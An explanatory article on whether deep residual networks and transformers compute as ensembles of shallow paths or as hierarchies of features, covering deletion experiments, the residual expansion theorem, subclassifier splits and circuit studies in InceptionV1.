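# Ensembles or feature hierarchies: how deep networks compute, and what counts as understanding them

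## Layers, residual connections and averaging

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose the form of the steps, and a training procedure sets the numbers in them, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs on a large set of examples come close to the desired ones. Engineers can therefore write out every operation in a network and still be unable to explain what the operations do together.

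Researchers have proposed several descriptions at that higher level, and two of them are in tension. One treats a trained network as something like a committee of many partly redundant subnetworks whose outputs add up. The other treats it as a hierarchy in which later stages build complex properties of the input from simpler ones. To compare the two, a reader needs to know what a layer is, how most modern networks connect their layers, and what averaging can and can't do for a set of predictors.

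### Plain and residual networks

The smallest unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. (A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.) A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, so its output is a list of numbers, a vector. Without the non-linear function, a single layer could replace any stack of layers, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Activations are the numbers that a network produces internally while it processes an input, so they change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

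In a plain network each layer replaces its input with its output. If y₀ is the input and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the layers, the result is

y₃ = f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀))).

The third layer has no access to the original input except through whatever the first two layers passed on.

Past a certain depth, adding layers to a plain network makes it worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The deeper network's top choice was wrong on 28.54% of the test images, compared with 27.94% for the shallower one. The deeper network also did worse on the examples it had trained on, so overfitting (memorising the training examples at the expense of new ones) can't explain the difference. It could have matched the shallower network's error by copying its layers and using the extra ones to pass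 their input through unchanged, but training didn't find that solution or anything as good.

He and colleagues changed what each layer has to learn. In their residual network a group of layers computes only a correction, which the network then adds to the group's input:

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁).

A unit of this kind is a residual block. If a block works best by leaving its input unchanged, training only has to push its weights towards zero. With this one change, extra depth began to reduce error, which fell from 27.88% at 18 layers to 25.03% at 34. The added connections had no trainable weights in this comparison, so the gain came from the network's structure rather than its size.

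Written out for n blocks, the equation becomes

yₙ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) + … + fₙ(yₙ₋₁).

The network can be read as a committee because its output is a sum of contributions, or as a hierarchy because each contribution depends on the running total of everything before it. Much of the later disagreement is between these two readings. Supporters of the committee reading expand the sum further, into separate routes from input to output. Both readings are consistent with the algebra, so only experiments on trained networks can show which one describes them better.

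Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are residual too. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maps each token to a vector called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vectors they receive, so each layer contains two residual blocks. A last step converts the final vector into a score for every token that could come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so layer 40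 can use something that layer 3 added even if the layers in between did not use it.

In some recent models, earlier layers' contributions no longer pass along unchanged. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a transformer with several parallel residual streams, which the network mixes between layers using coefficients that depend on the input. It's not clear that the mixing helps much, though. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of a model with 15 billion parameters. The average benchmark score was 52.4 with an ordinary single stream, 55.0 with parallel streams and DeepSeek's type of mixing, and 55.4 with parallel streams and no mixing. Without mixing, the state is wider but is still a plain running sum.

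### Features and interventions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. An image network might represent a vertical edge or a dog's ear, and a language model might represent the fact that a text is in French. Networks often represent a feature as a direction in activation space, and the further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

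Finding a feature inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. To test that, researchers change something inside the network and see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the two main ways to do this, using the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

The simpler intervention is ablation, in which the researcher removes a component, or replaces its output with zeros or with its average over many texts, and runs the prompt again. If the model no longer answers "Rome", the component mattered, but it could have mattered for several reasons. The activations also carry the information that the text is in English and that the sentence states a fact about a location, and damage to either might change the answer.

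Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves one internal activation, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the corresponding activation with the saved one partway through. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Both prompts have the same language and sentence form, so the comparison does not measure their effects. To find where the model handles language, the researcher would instead patch from the Italian version of the same prompt.

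Both interventions can mislead when a network contains redundancy. Suppose that either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce the right answer. Spoiling A alone changes nothing, because B still works, so A can look idle. Copying A's healthy activation into a run where both components received the wrong information restores the answer and reveals what A can do. If the answer instead needs both components, spoiling either one breaks it, but repairing only one doesn't restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish tests of whether an activation is necessary from tests of whether it is sufficient. The distinction matters for the committee view, which is a claim about redundancy, because an ablation can be harmless either when the component does nothing or when other components can do the same job.

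Patching results also hold only for the kinds of prompt the researcher tried. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows that corrupting the prompt differently, or measuring the effect differently, can also lead to a different interpretation of the same model.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, delete a whole block from a residual network by replacing yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) with yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁. The next block then receives the running total without the deleted block's term. Deleting a layer from a plain network is much more disruptive because it cuts the only route from input to output.

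### What averaging can do

In statistics, an ensemble is a set of predictors whose outputs are combined, usually by averaging. The standard example is the random forest, which contains hundreds of decision trees. A decision tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests (is the applicant's income above a certain level, has she missed a payment) until it reaches an answer. A tree with enough tests can fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones, so changing a few examples can produce a noticeably different tree. To make the trees in a forest differ, the training procedure gives each one a random sample of the examples and a random handful of input variables to choose from at each test.

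Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018), in *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, show the effect on a toy problem. They place 400 training points on a square. Points inside a small central circle belong to one class and points outside it to the other, except that each outside point has a 15% chance of carrying the wrong label. A single fully grown tree fits all the wrong labels and so misclassifies a patch of the square around many of them. The patches differ from tree to tree, so averaging the trees removes many of them. The forest reaches 84% accuracy on new points, compared with about 90% for a perfect rule, which is limited only by the noise in the labels.

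How much averaging helps depends on how far the members' errors go together. Take M predictors whose errors all have the same variance s² (the average squared distance of the error from its mean), and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them: 0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they move in lockstep. Then

variance of the average error = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/M.

The variance of a sum of M errors has M² terms, one for each ordered pair of errors. Each of the M terms that pairs an error with itself contributes s², and each of the other M(M − 1) terms, which pair two different errors, contributes r·s². The average is the sum divided by M, so its variance is the total of these terms divided by M², which gives the formula.

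If s² = 1, r = 0.6 and M = 8, the variance of the average is 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65. With eight predictors whose errors were unrelated, it would be 0.125. As M grows, the second term approaches zero and the variance approaches 0.6. Eight members already remove 0.35 of the 0.40 that averaging can remove, so adding more can reduce the variance by at most another 0.05.

These values are based on an experiment by Olson and colleagues, who also trained a neural network on the toy problem and split it into eight sub-networks, whose errors had an average correlation of 60%. Their correlation is for right and wrong classifications, while the formula is for numerical errors, so 0.65 is an illustration and not a measurement of that network.

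When r is positive, one can think of each member's error as a part shared with the others plus a part of its own. Averaging shrinks only the second part. If all the trees learn from records that understate the same risk, a larger forest will understate it just as much, but more consistently. The formula makes the ensemble look more accurate than it is in this case, because variance measures scatter around the mean error, and a constant mistake that every member makes doesn't affect it.

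### What do extra layers add?

According to the ensemble account, a network's output is largely the combined output of many partly redundant subnetworks. No single subnetwork is essential, and having many helps mainly because some of their errors cancel.

The hierarchical-feature account is the view that later layers compute new, more complex features from the features of earlier layers. For images, the conventional sequence runs from edges to shapes to whole objects. On this view, the order of the layers is essential because a layer that detects objects needs the shapes detected by earlier layers as input.

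The two accounts differ on what the extra layers in a very deep network do. He and colleagues write that stacking more layers can enrich the "levels" of features. Olson and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers of such networks may serve more as an averaging mechanism than as further levels of a hierarchy. The drop from 27.88% to 25.03% error is consistent with both, because better features and better averaging would each lower the error. If the extra layers mostly average, removing a few of them should raise the error only slightly, and the benefit of adding more should level off as the formula describes. If they compute new features, there should be inputs that the shallower network can't handle at all, and the deeper network should lose the corresponding abilities when the layers responsible are removed.

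People who argue about this are often answering different questions. They may be explaining why a network generalises (does well on inputs it never saw in training), how it computes its outputs, or why it gave a particular answer to one input. Suppose a bank uses a random forest of 500 trees to decide on loans, and refuses an applicant. The variance formula helps to explain why forests tend to do well on new applicants. The list of trees, with the rule for averaging them, fully describes how this forest computes. Neither explains why this applicant was refused. For that, someone has to follow her application through the trees and find, say, that 430 of them ended in a refusal, most after testing for a missed payment.

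The same questions are harder to separate in neural networks. Olson and colleagues mainly want to explain generalisation. They start from the finding that large networks can fit their training examples perfectly even when the labels have been shuffled at random, which makes it puzzling that the same kind of network does well on new data. Elhage and colleagues want to know how a transformer computes, and compare their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. In *PatchLens*, a study of a teaching tool for non-experts, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out that someone can know all the parts of a transformer and still have no idea how it arrived at a given prediction.

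Evidence about one of these questions may not settle the others. For example, a network might be reliable on new inputs largely because it averages many subnetworks, while each of those subnetworks works by building complex features out of simple ones.

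## The ensemble account

Researchers mean different things when they call a neural network an ensemble. The members may be whole networks trained separately and then averaged, overlapping subnetworks inside a single network, or the routes that information can take through the blocks of a residual network. Averaging separate networks has a large and well-documented benefit, and much of the argument is about how far that benefit extends to the parts of a single network.

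### Separate networks and overlapping ones

In a 2021 summary of their research for Microsoft Research, Allen-Zhu and Li describe training an image network ten times on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, changing only the random seed. The ten networks were about equally accurate, with a mean of 81.51% and a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 84.69%, which could only happen if the networks made different mistakes.

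Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the average of all ten networks as if it were one large network. Most of the gain disappeared, and accuracy was 81.83%. Having ten parts is clearly not enough to give a model the benefit of a ten-member ensemble. This is a problem for explaining a single network's success by the ensemble inside it, because the parts of a single network always train together. The explanation could still be right, since one network may already contain some averaging, in which case training ten jointly would add little.

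Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the gain to differences in the features each network learns. A photograph of a car usually shows headlights, wheels and windows, and any one of these is enough to classify it. In their theory, the randomness in training determines which of these features a network learns. Once the learned features classify most of the training images correctly, too little error remains for the network to learn the others, so it memorises the remaining images instead. A second network learns a different selection, and averaging the two networks' outputs uses both. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that the gain comes from reducing variance, partly because 100 networks typically do no better than ten. But the variance formula predicts the same plateau when errors are correlated, so this observation fits both explanations.

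Dropout is a training method that deliberately creates overlapping subnetworks. At each step it switches off a random selection of neurons and updates the weights of the rest. A network with h neurons that can be switched off has 2ʰ possible subnetworks. *Maxout Networks* (2013) compares dropout with bagging, which trains separate models on random samples of the data, as in a random forest. But dropout trains each subnetwork for only one step, and the subnetworks share weights, so each step also changes other subnetworks.

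Nobody can run all 2ʰ subnetworks to combine their predictions. If dropout switched off half the neurons during training, engineers instead use the whole network with its weights halved. For a network with one layer of weights, this shortcut gives exactly the geometric mean of all the subnetworks' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. This works because taking the geometric mean of the probabilities amounts to averaging the scores behind them, and each input is present in half of the subnetworks, so it contributes half its weight to the average. Deeper networks have a non-linear function between the layers, so halving the weights gives only an approximation.

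*An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) describes an ensemble of 360 independent networks that, unlike those in dropout, do not share weights. Each has its own resampled data and one fixed selection of neurons. Comparing this ensemble with dropout suggests that sharing weights affects the outcome, so a dropout network is not just a version of the ensemble that takes less computation.

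### Unrolling a residual network into paths

Residual networks contain many routes from input to output whether or not anyone uses dropout. The last of three blocks computes

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂).

Since y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁), this is the same as

y₃ = y₁ + f₂(y₁) + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁)),

and substituting y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) gives

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))).

The expression is exact. A path is one route through it that either enters or skips each block. If 1 stands for entering and 0 for skipping, the eight paths run from 000 to 111. One path enters no blocks, three enter one, three enter two, and one enters all three.

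Every additional block doubles the number of paths, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, or about 18 quadrillion for 54 blocks. Deleting a block removes every path that enters it, which is exactly half. Veit and colleagues point out that a plain network can be unrolled in the same way, neuron by neuron, but its paths all have the same length because each passes through every layer.

### Deleting and reordering blocks

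Veit and colleagues tested whether these paths depend on one another. They trained a residual network with 110 layers in 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, which is like CIFAR-100 but has ten classes. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer version of VGG, a plain image network. Deleting any one layer of VGG reduced it to guessing, with an error rate of about 90%. In the residual network, deleting a single block usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where the damage was modest. A 200-layer residual network trained on larger photographs gave similar results.

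One harmless deletion is weak evidence for an ensemble, because the block may have been making only a small correction. Veit and colleagues therefore deleted several blocks at once. An ensemble should get worse gradually as it loses members, and the network's error did rise smoothly, from about 6% when intact to around 20% with ten blocks deleted. With twenty deleted, performance dropped severely. They describe the loss from the first ten deletions as slight, although the network made roughly three times as many mistakes as before.

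Ten deletions leave only one path in 1,024. To explain why the network still works, Veit and colleagues look at which paths survive. After d deletions from n blocks, the surviving fraction of the paths that enter x blocks is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. With n = 54 and d = 10, about 34% of the paths through 5 blocks survive, and 8% of those through 11, but only 0.035% of those through 27. Deletion mostly removes long paths, so a network that relies on short ones would lose much less than the total count suggests.

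In another experiment they swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, which created paths that did not exist during training, with later transformations coming before earlier ones. The error again rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling, whereas a few swaps should have ruined the network if every block depended on receiving exactly the features that its predecessor computes. This is evidence against a strict hierarchy in which each block is a separate level. It is weaker evidence against a looser hierarchy, because they swapped only blocks with compatible dimensions and left the resolution-reducing blocks in place, which preserved the coarse order of the network.

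### Which paths do the training

Path lengths follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. In a 54-block network, the average path passes through 27 blocks and more than 95% of paths pass through between 19 and 35, but the paths contribute very unequally to training.

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradients are computed from output to input, and the signal tends to shrink with every layer it passes through. In very deep plain networks, so little reaches the early layers that they hardly learn. To measure this effect, Veit and colleagues ran images normally through a trained 54-block network, then sent the signal back through only k randomly chosen blocks, using the skip connections to bypass the rest. They took 1,000 measurements for each k.

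The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. To find the total gradient from all paths of a given length, they multiplied the typical gradient by the number of such paths. Almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network using a random 23 of its 54 blocks at each step, so that the average path during training entered 11.5 blocks. Its test error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, and the difference was not statistically significant.

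These results help explain how such deep networks can be trained, but they are much weaker evidence against hierarchy. Each block contains two layers, so the paths that carry the gradient are 10 to 34 layers long, which is "relatively shallow" only compared with 110 layers. Veit and colleagues note that earlier plain networks captured complex concepts within about half a dozen layers. Even in the short-path experiment, every training step ran a chain of 23 blocks, and each block's input was a sum that included the output of the blocks before it.

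Researchers still use path counts to describe networks. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) defines effective depth as the average length of a network's paths. A two-layer block with a skip connection has one path of length 2 and one of length 0, so its effective depth is 1. This average weights every path equally, although most paths contributed almost nothing to the gradient in Veit and colleagues' measurements. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) define the term differently for language models, basing it on how similar the network's states are from layer to layer. They show that a running sum makes these states look alike even when every layer adds something new, so a low effective depth doesn't prove that layers go unused.

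The paths that matter may also change during training. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, argue that they get longer. In their model of a network with depth p, the influence of paths of length r is proportional to

C(p − 1, r − 1) · βʳ,

where β grows with the overall size of the network's weights. The first factor counts the paths, and the second favours short ones when β is small and long ones when it is large. In a very deep network the influence peaks at a fraction β/(1 + β) of the full depth. That is about 9% of the depth for β = 0.1, a third for β = 0.5 and two thirds for β = 2. With a common choice of starting weights, the peak lies below half the depth. As the weights grow during training, it moves towards longer paths.

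Littwin and Wolf's derivation borrows from the physics of spin glasses, materials in which many magnetic particles interact at random, and they acknowledge that some of its assumptions do not hold for real networks. Their experiments are small. In a ten-layer network trained to tell apart 50 artificial clusters of points, the trainable scale factors of most layers grew steadily, and in a network without such factors the weights grew instead. Both results support the proposed mechanism, but neither directly measures the gradient from paths of different lengths. Veit and colleagues did measure it, but in a network that had already finished training, so their result can't show whether the range of contributing path lengths had shifted. Littwin and Wolf also make a good objection that the simplest ensemble account, a collection of shallow networks, would not explain why deep residual networks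 are more accurate than real ensembles of standard ones.

### Why the outputs of paths don't add up

Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016) point out in *Wider or Deeper* that paths can't be run separately and their outputs then combined, as the members of an ordinary ensemble can. The second block receives y₀ + f₁(y₀) as a single input, and if f₂ is non-linear, f₂(a + b) generally differs from f₂(a) + f₂(b).

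A network with two blocks and a single number as its state can show the problem. Let y₀ = 1, f₁(y) = −2y and f₂(y) = max(0, y), the ReLU function. The first block changes the running total to 1 − 2 = −1. The second block turns −1 into 0, so it adds nothing and the output is −1.

Evaluating the four paths separately gives a different answer. Skipping both blocks gives 1. The path through the first block alone gives −2, and the path through the second alone gives max(0, 1) = 1. The path through both gives max(0, −2) = 0. These add up to 0. The error comes mostly from the path through the second block alone, because it feeds 1 into f₂, whereas the actual network feeds it −1. If both blocks were linear, the four results would add up to the network's actual output.

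Wu and colleagues conclude that the number of subnetworks grows linearly with the number of blocks. They count one subnetwork for each term in the residual sum, which gives 55 for a 54-block network. Even these subnetworks are not independent, since each block's term depends on the outputs of the blocks before it.

The objection doesn't affect the deletion and reordering results, which Veit and colleagues obtained without adding up any paths. It undermines the explanation of those results, in which losing half the paths is like losing half the members of a committee. Veit and colleagues are careful to say that residual networks are "not strict ensembles". Residual networks and ensembles both decline gradually, but a network could decline gradually for other reasons.

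### The Residual Expansion Theorem

There is a correct way to write a residual network as a sum over combinations of blocks. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply the output of every block by a number λ, so that each block computes z + λF(z). They prove that a stack of n such blocks computes

R(z) = z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) + terms in λ³ and higher.

The first sum runs over all blocks, and the second over all pairs in which block i comes before block j. F′ⱼ(z) is the derivative of block j at the original input, which is the rate at which the block's output changes as its input changes.

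The proof adds one block at a time. If X is the running total before the last block, that block adds λFₙ(X). A Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point using its derivatives there, turns this into λFₙ(z) + λF′ₙ(z)(X − z) plus smaller terms. To a first approximation, X − z is λ times the sum of the earlier blocks' outputs, and substituting this sum gives the terms for pairs of blocks.

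In the two-block example with λ = 0.1, the first block brings the total to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the second adds 0.08, for an output of 0.88. The expansion gives

1 + 0.1 × (−2 + 1) + 0.01 × (1 × −2) = 1 − 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.88.

Adding up separate paths gives the wrong total even with these small updates. The path through both blocks would contribute 0.1 × max(0, −0.2) = 0, and the total would be 0.9. The theorem gives the missing −0.02 because it uses the change in the second block's response to the original input when the first block alters that input slightly, rather than feeding the first block's output alone into the second block. The members of this so-called ensemble are therefore not the subnetworks obtained by tracing paths.

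With λ = 1, the same expansion gives 1 − 1 − 2 = −2, while the true output is −1. The first block moves the total from 1 to −1, past the kink at zero where the slope of ReLU drops from 1 to 0, but the expansion still uses the slope at 1. In this example the expansion is exact up to λ = 0.5 and wrong beyond that. More terms wouldn't help, since all the higher derivatives of ReLU at 1 are zero. Smooth functions have no kinks, but the omitted terms can still be too big to ignore if the updates are large. Kinks are a practical concern because Dherin and Munn's own experiments use ReLU blocks.

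The first-order terms resemble a committee, because each block acts on the same original input and the results are added together, or averaged when λ = 1/n. The second-order terms describe how a later block responds to what an earlier one has added. This is composition, which a hierarchy of features needs. Dherin and Munn present the theorem as a verification of the ensemble view, though they acknowledge that the analogy is inexact because the paths share parameters. But the expansion contains both kinds of term, so which account is right depends on how large each kind is in a trained network.

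Some of Dherin and Munn's results suggest that composition matters. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 without normalisation, the rescaling of activations that usually keeps very deep networks stable. With 1,000 layers, accuracy was 81.52% for λ = 1/n and 86.82% for λ = 1/√n. With 100 layers the gap was smaller, 87.53% against 89.02%. The larger λ, 1/√n, gives relatively more weight to the higher-order terms, and they suggest that 1/n may suppress these terms too much. But 1/√n also enlarges the first-order terms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of composition.

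A more direct test is to replace depth with parallel computation. *Multi-Residual Networks* (Abdi and Nahavandi, 2016) puts several functions into each residual block. The functions take the same input and cannot use each other's output, so the extra ones add ensemble members without adding levels to the hierarchy. On CIFAR-10, a 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42%, compared with a published 6.37% for a 110-layer residual network with the same number of parameters. Parallel functions could evidently replace much of the deeper network's depth.

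Some depth was still necessary, though. An 8-layer network of the same size, with 23 functions per block, had an error of 7.37%. Among smaller networks, an 8-layer one with four functions per block had an error of 9.28%, compared with 7.75% for an ordinary 24-layer one. Abdi and Nahavandi conclude that parallel functions are the better use of parameters only once a network has passed a certain depth. Wu and colleagues took a similar approach on ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their best network has only 17 residual blocks but is much wider, and it outperformed a 200-layer one. They could have made it shallower but chose not to, because they consider an appropriate depth vital for learning good features. In both studies, additional depth seems to act increasingly like additional width after the first dozen or so layers, so those first layers could still form a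 hierarchy.

### Splitting the last layer

Olson and colleagues look for an ensemble in plain networks, where there are no skip connections to create paths of different lengths. Their networks have ten hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 100 neurons each. The final step takes the 100 activations of the last hidden layer, h₁ to h₁₀₀, and computes a single score,

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₀₀h₁₀₀,

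whose sign determines the class. One can divide this sum among several subclassifiers by splitting each weight into parts. A weight of 0.6 might become 0.5 + 0.1, or 2 − 1.4, so there are infinitely many ways to do it.

Olson and colleagues narrow the choice of split with three conditions. The parts of each weight must add up to the original weight, so that the subclassifiers' scores add up to the network's score. Each subclassifier must ignore a random half of the neurons, so the subclassifiers are likely to differ. Each must also classify every training example correctly. The researchers then search for a split with a linear program, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities.

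In the toy problem with 400 points and a circle in the middle, they looked for eight subclassifiers. The first two conditions leave about 300 numbers free to vary, and the third imposes 3,200 inequalities on them, one for each subclassifier and training point, so a solution is far from guaranteed. In several experiments on networks with few hidden layers, they could not find one.

Olson and colleagues did find an ensemble of eight subclassifiers in the ten-layer network. Each subclassifier was right on about 79% to 82% of new points, and the whole network on about 85%. The network could beat its best subclassifier only because the subclassifiers made partly different mistakes, as their error correlation of 60% also indicates. A network with one hidden layer and a handful of neurons could have fit the circle, so there were no complicated features for the later layers to learn. The researchers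 infer that these layers mostly reduced variance. On that basis, they suggest that the deepest layers of residual networks work like bagging, although they did not test this on a residual network.

They also compared neural networks with random forests on 116 real data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection covering areas such as agriculture, credit scoring and health. Half the sets had 601 or fewer examples, and the networks had on average 155 parameters per training example. The networks were nearly as accurate as the forests on new cases, although models with so many parameters might be expected to memorise the noise. The forest was more accurate on 72 of the 116 sets, but only by 2.4 percentage points on average, and dropout narrowed the gap to 1.5.

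Olson and colleagues then split the networks for some of the two-class problems into ten subclassifiers each. The subclassifiers' errors were weakly correlated on every data set. On a tic-tac-toe data set, the correlation was about 0.25, and the whole network did better than its best subclassifier. On a set of Australian credit applications, however, they report that the best subclassifier outperformed the whole network by 6%.

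The neural network's advantage over the forest on the monks-2 data set is hard to attribute to averaging. The network reached 90.3% accuracy and the forest 62.9%, which is below the 65.0% from always guessing the more common class. The forest averages 500 trees, so a lack of averaging can't be its problem. The network presumably computed something useful that the trees did not.

All of this evidence comes from small data sets and small networks. The linear program shows that the last layer can be divided into accurate, moderately independent classifiers, but the analysts chose that split, and nothing in the network distinguishes those classifiers from other possible ones. The classifiers also share everything below the final weights. In the circle example, all eight subclassifiers use the same 100 neurons, which depend on the same nine earlier layers, so the split would look the same if those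 layers had built an elaborate hierarchy.

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) largely remove the first two of these worries in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. In wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they kept a random group of neurons in the last hidden layer rather than searching for a favourable split. They set the other neurons to zero and measured the error without retraining. Beyond a certain group size, the gap between this error and that of an ensemble of 20 whole networks shrank in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of neurons kept. Averaging w independent measurements reduces random error at the same rate. A random group of about 100 of the 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, or about 200 of the 1,024 on CIFAR-100, was enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly. Such a group was also enough to reconstruct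 the whole layer almost perfectly, and the remaining errors looked like independent noise.

Wide networks developed this redundancy only when they were trained with weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, and until they made no errors on the training set. In smaller groups of neurons, error fell faster than averaging would predict as neurons were added. The errors in reconstructing the layer were also correlated, because the neurons outside the group carried information that the group lacked. Doimo and colleagues conclude that as a network gets wider, it first uses the extra neurons for new features and only later for copies of existing ones. The copies make up an ensemble in a fairly literal sense, but they all depend on the same lower layers for the features they copy.

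## The hierarchical-feature account

The hierarchical-feature account is a claim about where such shared features come from. For it to hold, the network must compute its later features from its earlier ones, and changing an intermediate feature must change the later features and, through them, the output. A dog detector meets both conditions if it takes input from snout and fur detectors, and if switching off the snout detector makes the network worse at recognising dogs.

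People sometimes defend the account with evidence that supports only a weaker claim. Differences between layers don't distinguish a hierarchy from an ensemble, whose members also differ. Researchers can often decode a concept from a layer by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the layer's activations and predicts, say, whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but in a residual network it may have been present since the first layer, and the later layers may never use it.

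### From the visual cortex to convolutional networks

The idea of a feature hierarchy comes from neuroscience. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at one angle, and proposed that these cells combine signals from simpler ones. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in the neocognitron, an artificial network he published in 1980, and later convolutional networks kept it. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Each neuron takes input from only a small part of the layer below, but that part covers more of the original image with every layer, so later layers can detect larger features.

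Resemblance to a brain is weak evidence that deep networks compute with a hierarchy of features. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, compares the inference to explaining how aeroplanes fly by pointing to birds' wings. Roughly ten times as much information also flows backwards through the visual cortex as forwards, and an ordinary convolutional network has no equivalent of this backward flow.

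Duede also argues that we can't conclude that deep networks build complex concepts out of simple ones just because they all feed the output of one function into the next. Functions can be composed without the intermediate values meaning anything. He is just as doubtful about saliency maps, the heatmaps that mark which pixels affected an output, because a single map fits many different explanations of what the network was doing. He is right that the architecture alone can't show whether a network builds concepts this way, so better evidence has to come from inside particular networks.

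### Reading a circuit from its weights

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked for such evidence in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of a network and correspond to directions in activation space. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks that learn different tasks. Their evidence for the third claim was anecdotal and came mainly from finding the same curve detectors and a few other simple features in several architectures.

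One of their circuits detects cars. A neuron in the middle-to-late layers of InceptionV1 responds to cars, and its inputs include neurons in earlier layers that respond to wheels and car windows. A separate grid of weights connects each input to the car neuron, with one weight for each position. These weights make the car neuron respond to wheels at the bottom of the grid and windows at the top.

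In a simplified version with invented numbers, the grid has only a top half and a bottom half. A wheel adds 2 to the car neuron's total if it is in the bottom half and subtracts 1 if it is in the top half. A car window adds 2 in the top half and subtracts 1 in the bottom half. The neuron then subtracts 3 and applies ReLU, which turns negative totals into 0. An upright car gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the neuron fires. Wheels alone in the bottom half give 2 − 3 = −1, and an upside-down car gives −1 − 1 − 3 = −5, so the neuron outputs 0 in both cases. The car neuron has computed "windows above wheels", which neither of its inputs represents.

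Olah and colleagues found that each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. Where the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later detector checks for a short piece of curve at each point along the curve. The weights from early detectors with the opposite orientation are negative. To test their description of the algorithm, the researchers used it to set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, and the result behaved much like the original.

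InceptionV1 detects dog heads with a circuit that spans four layers. Two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads, inhibit each other and then feed into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. It is striking that training produced this structure, because the network could have relied on eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

These circuits are good evidence that the network computes later features from earlier ones, because the weights determine how each feature is computed. They are weaker evidence about how much the circuits affect the network's output. *Zoom In* doesn't report how much worse the network gets at recognising cars without its car neuron, and it leaves to a later article the test of editing the dog-head circuit's weights. It also mentions many small weights whose role the researchers don't understand, and more direct routes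 into the dog-head neurons that bypass the mirrored pathways. Because such networks are redundant, these weights and routes could matter.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

In the layer after the car circuit, InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car neuron. Another neuron in the network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons like these make circuits hard to interpret. If two neurons each respond to five features, a connection between them could represent any of 25 connections between features.

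Olah and colleagues call this arrangement superposition, and they think it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. In a space with n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can assign these nearly perpendicular directions to features that rarely occur together, such as cars and dogs.

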